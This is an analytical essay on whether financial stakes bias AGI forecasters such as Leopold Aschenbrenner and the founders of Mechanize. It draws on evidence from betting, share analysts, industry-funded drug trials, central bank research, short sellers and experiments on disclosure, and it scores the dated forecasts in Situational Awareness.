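An Epoch employee replied that Leong's attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people would naturally use their knowledge for whatever purposes they thought best, and that the AI safety community would be worse off if it relied only on forecasts by committed safety advocates. Another commenter argued that Epoch could either hire people with varied opinions and accept that some would consider an automation startup harmless or beneficial, or hire only people who expected AGI soon and thought it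 very dangerous, which would bias its forecasts.

The dilemma is less strict than this suggests, because forecasting when AGI will arrive is different from being willing to speed it up. Someone pointed out in the replies that a person can expect AGI in several decades and still oppose acceleration, or think the risk of extinction is as low as 1 in 1,000 and consider that far too high. An institute could therefore employ people with a wide range of timelines without hiring anyone who wanted to start a company like Mechanize. It would probably still lose some variety, since people's views on speed and danger tend to be correlated.

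Leong accepted that screening could have bad side effects and wrote that the founders' conduct had left institutes without a good option. Leong thought donors might reasonably refuse to pay for the training of someone who would later work against their goals, but that readers should listen to the best forecasters whatever their outlook. In hiring, Leong cared about character as well as opinions, and would be willing to support an honest, wise and responsible person with completely opposite views.

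The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the founders misused knowledge gained at Epoch. Another participant objected that nobody had said what information they had used or how. Epoch publishes much of its research, and anyone may use published work to start a company. Skill at designing hard tests for AI is also different from a secret that a lab or safety researcher has shared in confidence. Employees can hardly leave such a skill behind when they change jobs. Leong wanted the field to consider professional limits on using such knowledge, but none existed when the founders left.

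Leong also predicted that Epoch would probably find it harder to raise money, because donors worried about AI risk would now have less reason to support it. This was wrong about at least its main donor, which has given Epoch far more since the launch than before it. Damage to informal cooperation would be much harder to detect, because people seldom announce that they have decided to say less.

The same concern applies to Aschenbrenner's social circle. He shared an office with Patel and hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In 2024, Patel told him that people would be surprised how much of Patel's insight came from Aschenbrenner, Sholto Douglas and a couple of others. Friends in AI research have always exchanged ideas this way, but Aschenbrenner now runs a fund that can trade on what he hears. No report has accused him of using confidential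 information from these conversations. Graham Duncan, the investor who advises the fund, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman impressed him because they were insiders building a fund around their own view of AI. Researchers at the labs might see that insider position as a reason to be more careful about what they tell Aschenbrenner.

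## The case that a stake is harmless or improves a forecast

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics write on LessWrong, which has a strong culture of betting. By the site's norms, someone who turns down a bet that looks favourable given their stated beliefs should revise those beliefs. By that standard, a forecaster who has put money into AI is at least taking their own forecast seriously.

### Bets compared with funds

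Much of the argument for betting comes from economists at George Mason University. In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the favourite, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which published his forecasts, objected that this would help people who wanted to call him a partisan. Alex Tabarrok, one of the George Mason economists, replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a well-designed bet shows that a forecaster is not partisan. The model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama, and if Silver believed it, he should have been willing to take either side at those odds. Tabarrok suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which one only after the election, so that the bet would give him no reason to want either candidate to win.

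Choosing the side at random makes the forecaster neutral, but it does little to punish mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event whose true chance is 60%, and agrees to trade, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The ticket is really worth $60. If a coin toss decides who buys, the forecaster loses $20 on average when buying and gains $20 on average when selling, so over many bets the error costs nothing. A well-informed critic allowed to choose would always sell, and the error would cost the forecaster an average of $20 per bet.

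Aschenbrenner's investment is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it also gives him a reason to want one outcome, since no critic can make him take the other side of his fund's trades. Tabarrok designed his bet to avoid that incentive.

Tyler Cowen, who blogs with Tabarrok, thinks small bets reveal very little and that how people use all their money and time reveals much more. Bryan Caplan writes in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that Cowen responds to confident bettors by asking why people with such foresight don't own a successful hedge fund. Aschenbrenner owned one, and almost all his net worth was in it, according to Fortune (2026). By Cowen's standard, few forecasters have shown their beliefs more clearly than he has.

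Caplan answers that a forecast can be right without making its author rich, because investors may already agree with it. A share price also depends on many things besides the disputed question. In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok adds that a portfolio can reveal only a few coarse beliefs, since there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. A bet, by contrast, can isolate one question. In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan defends Tabarrok and their colleague Robin Hanson, describing their position as the simple claim that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right.

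Years before they co-founded Mechanize, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made bets of this kind, offering even odds that AI would progress more slowly than some people on LessWrong expected. They would win if AI reached no more than one of a list of milestones before 2026, according to the prediction market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early and paid.

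Barnett has also bet in the other direction. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, called enthusiasm for AI something like "mass hysteria" and bet Barnett that AI would still do poorly on his exams by January 2029. Barnett soon reported GPT-4's grade in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

These two bets showed that Barnett expected faster progress than Caplan and slower progress than the most enthusiastic people on LessWrong, and that his second expectation was wrong. His shares in Mechanize were a less precise guide to his forecast, because the company could do well under a wide range of timelines. A bet with a deadline also makes it harder to explain away a failed forecast.

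The other problem with treating a fund as a bet is that the manager may not lose money when the fund does. Suppose a manager puts $10 million of their own into a $1 billion fund, charges clients the traditional 2% of assets and 20% of profits, and bets heavily on faster AI. If the fund gains 50%, the manager makes about $124 million, nearly all of it from fees. If it loses 50%, the manager loses $5 million but collects about $20 million in fees, and so comes out about $15 million ahead before the costs of running the firm.

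In this example, the $10 million could be everything the manager owns. So the size of Aschenbrenner's stake compared with his fees matters more than whether it was almost all his net worth, as it was, and nobody has published that comparison. His stake probably became more like a real bet as he grew richer. He had turned down close to $1 million of equity when he left OpenAI, and his own money was probably a small part of the $225 million the fund reportedly started with. By July 2026 his accumulated fees and gains may have been worth a great deal, and he would have lost about two-thirds of whatever he had kept in the fund.

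Even then, the penalty depended on when the loss came. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, both after fees, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). A manager who takes a share of each year's profits could therefore still earn that share on money clients had invested since January, if the gain lasted until December.

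The losses did change how Aschenbrenner talks about risk. He described the firm's new position to investors as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." That is a lesson about borrowing, and it would be just as sensible if his AGI forecast were correct. Knab (2026), in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*, reports that Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, blames conviction itself because it leads investors to concentrate their holdings and borrow until one bad month can ruin them. A large stake is therefore good evidence that a forecaster is confident, and sometimes a sign of overconfidence.

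### Buying shares compared with funding a company

Some defenders say that owning AI shares does little to help AI companies. When someone buys Nvidia shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, not to Nvidia. A very large purchase may raise the price, which helps a company that issues new shares or pays its staff in them. But if the price rises above what other investors think the shares are worth, some of them will sell, and most of the effect will disappear. A researcher with savings in the big chip companies therefore has practically no influence on when AGI arrives.

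In a startup's funding round, the company receives the money and can spend it on staff and computers. Situational Awareness invested $500 million in the chip-making startup Source Foundry this way. A listed company can also raise money directly, as SharonAI did in the $1.6 billion private financing that the fund helped lead. An investment matters here if it gives the company new money, and a stock-market listing is only a rough guide to that.

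The fund's stake in Anthropic shows how misleading the guide can be. After Anthropic listed in November, BigGo Finance reported that about 70% of the fund was in public shares. A week earlier, Hedgeweek had described the fund as mostly private. The listing made the stake easier to sell, but Anthropic kept the money the fund had invested in its Series H round.

Even direct funding may change little if another investor would have paid instead. Jaan Tallinn hoped to displace less careful investors when he backed AI labs, and displacing other investors may be most of what an investor achieves in a crowded funding round. The first backer of a startup that nobody else wants to fund has much more influence. Selling training environments is the most direct of these activities, but its effect also depends on whether the labs could have got similar tasks elsewhere.

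The argument about listed shares is a sound reply to the claim that shareholders speed AI up, but it doesn't show that owning shares leaves a forecaster's judgement unbiased. Owning $50,000 of Nvidia shares may matter a lot to the forecaster even if it makes no difference to Nvidia. And if buying the shares barely affects the company, selling them would barely affect it either, so the forecaster could remove the conflict of interest without harming anyone. They would give up the return on the shares, which matters more if they planned to donate it.

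### Mission hedging

Under mission hedging, that lost return is a reason to own AI shares. A donor who worries about AI might need more money if AI advances quickly, because the danger would be closer and there would be more urgent work to fund. AI shares would probably do best then, so the donor may prefer them to an investment that earns more on average.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a donated dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. A donor can choose between AI shares, which do very well if progress is fast and very badly if it is slow, and an index fund that returns the same amount either way.

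| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in AI shares becomes | $2.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |
| $1 in the index fund becomes | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Good done per dollar donated | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Good done with the AI shares | 7.2 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Good done with the index fund | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The AI shares produce less money on average and about 27% more good. In general:

average good = (average return × average good per dollar) + covariance

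The covariance measures how strongly the return and the good done per dollar rise and fall together. For the AI shares, the formula gives 1.4 × 2 + 1.0 = 3.8. The index fund's return never changes, so its covariance is zero and the total is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0.

With these returns, AI shares are the better choice if a dollar does at least 1.23 times as much good in the fast case. That threshold seems low, but the true ratio could be lower still because other donors own AI shares too. Anthropic's co-founders alone have promised gifts worth $112 billion at the listing price. If AI advanced quickly, so much money might reach safety groups that another dollar would achieve little. If AI shares crashed, the same groups would lose donors at once, and a donor with an index fund could rescue the best of them. A donor whose peers are this exposed to AI would do better to own fewer AI shares than they do.

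The money also has to arrive in time. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and if progress were very fast, the most important decisions might come within months of the gains. Investors who borrow also risk being ruined by a temporary fall, which would leave them with nothing to donate when fast AI arrives. In July 2026 Situational Awareness lost two-thirds of its value without any sign that AI progress had slowed.

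The calculation also depends on the donor giving the money away and still judging well after making it. A legally binding pledge can secure the donation. The Anthropic employee who promised half of their equity to charity made such a pledge, but the investors in Aschenbrenner's fund have not. Good judgment is harder to guarantee. In the example, the AI shares lose their advantage if owning them makes the donor's giving about a fifth less effective, perhaps because the donor becomes reluctant to fund groups that want to slow AI down.

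A well-known forecaster's influence may matter more than their donations. If their timelines reach the vice-president, one slanted forecast could do more harm than they could repair with a few million dollars. Mission hedging makes most sense for donors whom nobody consults about AI.

### Openly favouring faster AI

Barnett co-founded Mechanize in line with his view that speeding up AI is probably good for the world, and his readers could see both the view and the business that followed from it. A safety researcher who opens an AI fund, by contrast, has to explain why they are making money from something they consider dangerous.

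In the discussion that Leong started, Barnett doubted that automating programming would set off runaway self-improvement. But he argued that the work would be justified even if it did, mainly because people alive now would get the benefits of AI sooner.

That defence depends on how much faster development raises the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it a year earlier would save 6 million people, while extinction would kill about 8 billion. If we count only people alive today and treat every death equally, this rough calculation favours having AI a year earlier if doing so raises the risk of extinction by less than about 1 in 1,300. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept only a much smaller increase. Barnett and his critics could therefore agree about the medical benefits and still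 disagree about Mechanize.

One critic asked whether Barnett was confident enough to "bet the house" against runaway self-improvement, and compared Mechanize to someone picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. Another participant was more sympathetic but doubted that founding Mechanize was the best way to help the world, even for someone who shared the founders' views. That objection applies only to a founder who claims to have chosen the company purely for the good it would do. Barnett needed to show only that the work was beneficial, since people are free to earn money from beneficial work.

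Critics also wanted to know whether Barnett would change his view if the evidence changed. His lost bet on timelines is encouraging, since he admitted the mistake and paid before the deadline. But admitting it cost him the wager and did not threaten his living. If he had decided while running Mechanize that faster AI was harmful, he would have had to give up the company or change what it sold.

Barnett did not say in that discussion what evidence would persuade him that acceleration was a mistake. A founder could answer much of the suspicion by naming such evidence in advance, for example a specified increase in the speed at which AI systems improve their successors. Readers could then check whether the founder changed their mind if that evidence appeared.

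### Warnings that would cost the speaker money

A stake can make people more convincing when they argue against their own financial interest. Dustin Moskovitz has said that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic should slow down. Tallinn has called for a limit on the computing power used to train new models, although he partly owned companies it would restrict.

Suppose half of the people who might call for a strict limit on AI training think it is necessary, and 90% of them say so. Of the other half, perhaps 30% would still call for a limit to get attention or grants if they had no money at stake, but only 5% would if they stood to lose money. Among people without a stake, sincere callers outnumber insincere ones by 90 to 30, so a listener should be 75% confident that the speaker means it. If the speaker stands to lose money, the ratio is 90 to 5, and the listener should be about 95% confident.

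That reasoning works only if the listener knows the statement goes against the speaker's interests, and outsiders often can't tell. When the head of an AI lab warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, many people assume the warning is an advertisement for a powerful product. If 60% of insincere speakers would give the warning because it was good for business, the listener's confidence would be only 60%, lower than for a speaker with no stake. A call for regulation can be just as ambiguous, because a large company may be able to afford to comply with rules that would stop its smaller rivals.

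Even a proposal that would clearly hurt the speaker may cost them little to make. If a limit on AI training would cost an investor $100 million, but the investor's support raises its chance of becoming law by only 1 in 10,000, that support costs $10,000 on average. A billionaire could easily spend that for a reputation as a responsible owner. Warnings carry more weight among colleagues, because an employee who urges Anthropic to delay a model can point out that the delay will cost everyone in the room money, and they know it is true.

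A fund's position is especially hard for outsiders to interpret. At the end of March 2026, Aschenbrenner's fund held put options on $8.46 billion of shares, covering nearly every major AI chip company. If he had warned in April that investors were paying too much for AI chips, he might have profited from the warning, or lost money if the options only insured his other holdings. Most listeners could not have known about the options in April, because a fund has 45 days after the end of a quarter to file its Form 13F. To them, the warning would have sounded like a costly admission from the best-known investor in AGI. Caplan usually prefers bets to portfolios as evidence of belief, but in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* he writes that anyone who predicts financial markets can fairly be asked what they own.

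## What other professions show about stakes, bias and disclosure

Critics of AI forecasters who own AI shares assume that money can bias an expert's judgement. Forecasters such as Joe Carlsmith respond by disclosing their holdings. Researchers have tested whether money biases judgement, and whether disclosure helps, by studying share analysts, drug companies, central bankers and short sellers. Like AGI forecasters, these groups give opinions that others rely on. Researchers can often compare those opinions with what happened later, or with the opinions of people who had less to gain.

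### How far conflicted experts differ from others

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale, which includes setting the price and finding buyers. Analysts at the same bank then tell investors whether the shares are worth buying. In the 1990s, analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They found 112 "buy" recommendations by the lead underwriter's own analysts in the first year after the listings, and 102 by analysts at other firms.

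| Average return compared with companies of similar size | Lead underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another firm's analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Someone who followed the underwriters' analysts would have done 18 percentage points worse over the year than someone who followed the others. Share prices rose less when the recommendation came from the underwriter, although that difference could be due to chance. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' recommendations, but by much too little.

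An underwriter's analyst wants to keep a client happy, and benefits from doing so whether or not the shares later rise. The founders of Mechanize, whose company sold to AI labs, were closer to this position than Leopold Aschenbrenner, who loses money himself if the shares he praises collapse.

Medicine has far more evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked,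 we would expect about 76 of 100 industry-funded studies to do so. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low.

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought bonds on a huge scale to stimulate the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists wrote much of the research on whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the policy in the United States, Britain and the euro area. The average estimate of the peak gain in output was 1.57%. Estimates were about 0.7 percentage points higher in studies written only by central bankers than in studies written only by academics. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant gain in output, but only half of the academic papers did.

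AI lab employees who forecast the effects of AI are in much the same position as these central bankers, because both are judging the effects of their employer's work, and nobody can yet settle what those effects are. But without a correct answer to compare with, the gap between the central bankers and the academics shows only that they disagree, and the academics could be the ones who are wrong.

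The gap is also disputed. In 2022 the economists Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek repeated part of the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme results, and could no longer show that the two groups' estimates differed. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied that the extreme estimates came from respected papers, which leading central bankers had cited in speeches. In their new analysis, central bankers' estimates were higher throughout the range, by 0.77 points near the bottom and 1.87 near the top, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

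Both sides of this dispute had a stake in it. Weale had sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, and Fabo and colleagues count his earlier estimate among the largest. Three of the four economists defending the original finding worked at central banks, so they were arguing against their employers' interests.

### Incentives or optimism

If experts with a financial stake hold different views from other experts, that doesn't prove that money caused the difference. A company may choose the bank whose analysts already think most highly of it, just as AI companies and funds may recruit people who are already optimistic about AI.

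Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the other companies' shares did better, so the analysts were not simply bad at their jobs. But each bank might still have honestly overrated the companies that hired it. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen. That looks like an attempt to prop up the price, but an analyst who sincerely thought the shares were worth $18 would also have found them attractive at $14.

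To help decide, the two researchers described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest. A poll cannot establish why analysts wrote what they did, but 10 of the 13 investment bankers who replied chose the explanation that reflected badly on their own industry.

Fabo and colleagues found more direct evidence in central bankers' job histories. Researchers who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with an improvement of about half a rank, such as moving halfway from economist to senior economist. The leaders of Germany's Bundesbank had publicly opposed the policy, and papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did. This would fit with researchers leaning towards their managers'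 views, but the Bundesbank evidence is statistically weak, and sceptics of the policy might also prefer to work there.

Trials of psychiatric drugs provide the cleanest test, because different funders have often paid to test the same drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gives the example of two antidepressants, Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was a sponsor than when the same drug was tested against the same rivals without that sponsorship. Companies' tendency to test better drugs can't explain this difference, because it is between trials of the same drug.

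An AI forecaster can't make the same forecast once with a stake and once without, so nobody can run this test on one. The nearest equivalent is to compare what the forecaster wrote before and after taking the stake, while allowing for developments in AI in between.

### How the bias gets in

In Oostrom's sample, trials of the same drugs were similar in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled, whoever paid for them, so the sponsors had not obviously rigged them. Most of the sponsorship effect arose afterwards, because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the analysis, most of the effect disappeared.

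Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a drug that is exactly as good as its rival, and five favour the drug by chance. If the company publishes those five and only one of the others, 83% of the published trials will favour its drug, and a reader could check all six papers without finding anything wrong.

The Cochrane reviewers also had difficulty finding fault with individual studies. Industry-funded research was no worse than other research by most standard measures of quality. It was better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But its conclusions matched its results less often, so some of the bias came from how researchers described their findings.

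Since 2005, leading medical journals have accepted only trials that researchers registered in advance, which makes it harder to hide a failure. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after this change, though other reforms at about the same time may explain part of the drop. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* still found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. This comparison does not hold the drug constant, so companies may have funded the most promising treatments alone.

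Employers can also influence what their researchers publish. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 24 central banks. Managers always reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks and often did so at another 21%. An economist who expects such a review may drop an awkward result before anyone objects.

These findings support the critics' concern about what a forecaster leaves out. A reader can check every argument in an AI investor's essay, find no mistakes, and still learn little about the analyses the fund chose not to publish. A group that updates its forecasts every few months, as the AI Futures Project does, can't hold back bad news as easily, because readers would notice a missing update.

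### Investors who publish after taking a position

Some short sellers come closer to Aschenbrenner's situation. After betting against a company, they publish their reasons and profit if readers sell. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) examines 124 of these campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011. The investors were small and could run out of money if an overpriced share kept rising, so they published to try to persuade the company's shareholders to sell sooner.

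After the short sellers published their reports, many more investors looked up the companies' official filings, many shareholders sold, and prices fell. Ljungqvist and Qian concluded that the short sellers were making money by correcting prices that had been too high. Someone can therefore take a position, publish to move the price, and still be telling the truth.

In *Short and Distort* (2020), the legal scholar Joshua Mitts examined 2,900 critical articles about medium-sized and large companies on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. Of these, 1,720 were written under pen names. After the pseudonymous articles, share prices typically fell and then rebounded sharply within days. Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion.

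In November 2016, for example, a blogger called SkyTides accused the medical device company Insulet of bribery and of paying off a whistleblower. The shares fell about 7%, from $35.21 to $32.77, but had more than recovered by the fourth trading day. The day before the article appeared, someone had bought a large number of put options, which would profit from a fall. Mitts found the same pattern across the pseudonymous attacks as a group, followed a few days later by trading in call options, which would profit from the rebound. He concedes that he cannot prove the authors made these trades, but very few other people could have known that the articles were coming.

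To explain why investors keep falling for such attacks, Mitts uses a model that the economists Bénabou and Laroque published in 1992. Investors don't know whether an author is honest, so they estimate how likely a report is to be right:

chance that the report is right = ρp + (1 − ρ)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Here ρ is the probability that the author is honest, p is how often the author's private information is correct, and q is how often a dishonest author reports it truthfully.

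Suppose a share will be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so that it trades at 50 cents. The author's information is right 80% of the time, a dishonest author reports it truthfully half the time, and investors think a new author is as likely to be honest as not. A report is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so a negative one pushes the price down to 35 cents. Once investors know that the author is dishonest, the report is no better than a coin toss and the price stays at 50 cents. A manipulator who used their real name could no longer move the price, but one with a pen name can open a new account and lower it by 15 cents again.

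Reputation is therefore one difference between the two results. Mitts compared pseudonymous attacks with similar ones under real names on the same website, and prices tended to reverse after the pseudonymous ones. The quality of the evidence is another difference. Short sellers like to cite Ljungqvist and Qian, and Asensio's *NBERS Study*, on a short seller's website, quotes them as saying that the strategy works only if the information is credible. The investors in Ljungqvist and Qian's sample published highly detailed, free reports. SkyTides, by contrast, inferred the whistleblower payment from a court's decision to seal some documents.

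Mitts has a stake in this debate too. In August 2018, weeks after releasing his analysis, he contacted Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had plunged after an anonymous post, according to The Japan Times (2022). Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller's Confession, and a Columbia Professor* reports that Farmland hired him as a consultant, and that at least two other companies in disputes with short sellers did the same within a year. Mitts disclosed his consulting in the published paper. His fiercest critic, Carson Block of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022) that Mitts's own data suggest investors mostly found the pseudonymous articles correct. Both men earn money from being believed on this subject, so their financial interests don't help readers decide which of them is right.

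Aschenbrenner writes under his own name and has a lot of reputation to lose, but readers may wait years to find out whether a forecast of AGI was any good. Insulet's share price, by contrast, showed within a week that an article was weak. The risk of losing their reputation makes forecasters careful mainly about claims that others can check soon. Investors may also have no argument to check. When Nebius shares jumped in May 2026, investors had learned from a filing only that Aschenbrenner's fund owned a large stake.

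### Why disclosure can make advice worse

If a stake can bias a forecaster, one response is to tell readers about it so they can adjust. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea with a jar of coins. They paid some participants to guess its value accurately, with advice from other participants who had better information about the jar. They paid some advisers more if the guess was accurate and others more if it was too high. Some of the advisers in the second group had to disclose this incentive.

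In the experiment, the advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their interest. The people guessing discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than without disclosure and the advisers earned more. Suppose the coins are worth $20. Without disclosure, an adviser might suggest $24 and the person guessing might say $23. With disclosure, the adviser might suggest $28, and a person who took off $3 would guess $25.

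*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two reasons why advisers might behave this way. Some exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Others feel that a warning permits them to be less scrupulous, and participants in a later experiment did judge biased advice as less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. When the researchers replaced the coins with the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh, disclosure again left the guessers worse off. A smaller group of advisers instead toned down their advice because they thought obvious exaggeration would fail.

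Advisers in these experiments have no public record to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), ran a later coin-jar experiment in which clients could rate their advisers. The ratings reduced exaggeration only when advisers did not have to disclose their conflict of interest. AI forecasters have reputations and many expert critics, so disclosure is less likely to increase exaggeration in their published forecasts than in the advice about coins.

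Other audiences probably make the listeners' mistake too. To discount advice correctly, people need to know roughly how much the conflict has changed it. Nobody knows how many months, if any, to add to a timeline because its author owns Anthropic shares. Readers may ignore the disclosure, or use it as an excuse to dismiss a forecast they already disliked.

Disclosure can also put pressure on people who receive advice in person. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment where participants chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die without revealing their interest, 52% of participants followed the advice. When the advisers revealed it, 81% followed the advice, even though they said they trusted it less. Disclosure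 had made refusing awkward, because a refusal would have suggested that the adviser was corrupt or that the participant was unwilling to help.

An official who meets a well-known forecaster privately might feel pressure to follow the forecaster's advice, especially if the forecaster begins by admitting to a large investment in AI. Someone reading an essay at home feels no such pressure. Participants in the dice experiments followed bad advice less often when they could choose in private or had time to think. They also felt less pressure when someone other than the adviser secretly told them about the conflict of interest.

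### When disclosure helps

In the coin-jar experiment, the researchers assigned the conflicts of interest, so advisers could not avoid them. Most forecasters, however, can decide whether to buy AI shares. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports experiments with real money in which some advisers could also choose whether to have a conflict. They could keep an arrangement that paid them at the client's expense, or switch to one that paid them only if the client benefited too. Most kept the conflict when it would stay secret. Far fewer did when they had to disclose it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict*.

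The effect of disclosure also depends on what advisers think their profession expects. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers understood that clients came first, and increased it when they understood that everyone looked after themselves. Doctors learn in training to put patients first. AGI forecasters have no shared training, and those who run funds move between a research community that values candour and an industry that rewards secrecy.

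A second opinion helps readers only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was slanted. These conditions are hard to meet for AGI timelines because many of the people who know most about AI have a stake in it, and even those without one disagree by decades. A more recent review, *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), recommends involving outside parties in disclosure and giving people time to deliberate.

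Evidence from American doctors suggests that disclosure works unevenly outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy cite research showing that after Massachusetts made drug companies' payments to doctors public, doctors in the state prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including cheap generic versions. A later federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those who had been accepting more.

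Forecasters might divide in a similar way. Someone with a few thousand dollars of Nvidia shares might sell them to avoid disclosing them in every article. Aschenbrenner has already said publicly that he runs an AI fund, and the publicity helped him find investors.

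## What the forecasts and policy advice of AI stakeholders show

Many AGI forecasters have published dated predictions, and filings show some of what they own, so readers can compare what they predicted with what they stood to gain. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the results don't fit the simple idea that a stake in AI makes people predict AGI sooner.

### Scoring *Situational Awareness*

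Aschenbrenner put dates on more of his claims than most people who write about AI. The table lists his main forecasts, what has happened so far, and the kinds of asset his fund has owned that would gain value if he was right.

| Forecast of June 2024 | Record to late 2026 | Fund assets that would gain |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-gigawatt computing cluster in 2026 | Correct | Data-centre and power companies, bitcoin miners |
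| A 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028 | Probably late | Data-centre and power companies, bitcoin miners |
| About $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Correct, perhaps too low | Makers of memory and data-centre equipment |
| Electricity as the tightest constraint | Well supported | Power producers, Bloom Energy, bitcoin miners |
| One big technology company earning AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Google had not reached it by May | Almost everything |
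| AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Open until the end of 2027 | Almost everything |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Little sign of it, but still open | Power and chip suppliers, perhaps not Anthropic |

Aschenbrenner forecast computing power by simple extrapolation. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the essay, he estimated that GPT-4's training cluster was equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then multiplied by ten every two years. He arrived at a million H100-equivalents and one gigawatt of power in 2026, and ten million H100-equivalents and ten gigawatts in 2028.

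Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 were very close. In November, the largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The record for computing capacity was about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May, and Epoch AI expected several sites to reach about a million by November. That record has doubled every seven months since 2024, almost exactly the rate Aschenbrenner forecast, since growing tenfold every two years means doubling every 7.2 months.

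The record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a site would reach 10 gigawatts in 2029. The largest site that Epoch expects to be finished in 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 gigawatts. Power is growing more slowly than computing because newer chips do more computing per watt. Aschenbrenner assumed one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, but Epoch's projections for Meta's Hyperion site imply about half that, including cooling. He thought companies would use any unexpected gain in efficiency to do more computing, not to save power.

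This matters for the fund because chip companies could do as well as he predicted even if power companies sell less electricity than he predicted. So far, electricity has been scarce enough to support the investment. Dubach reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines, and Meta has ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion alone. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker, had become the fund's largest listed holding.

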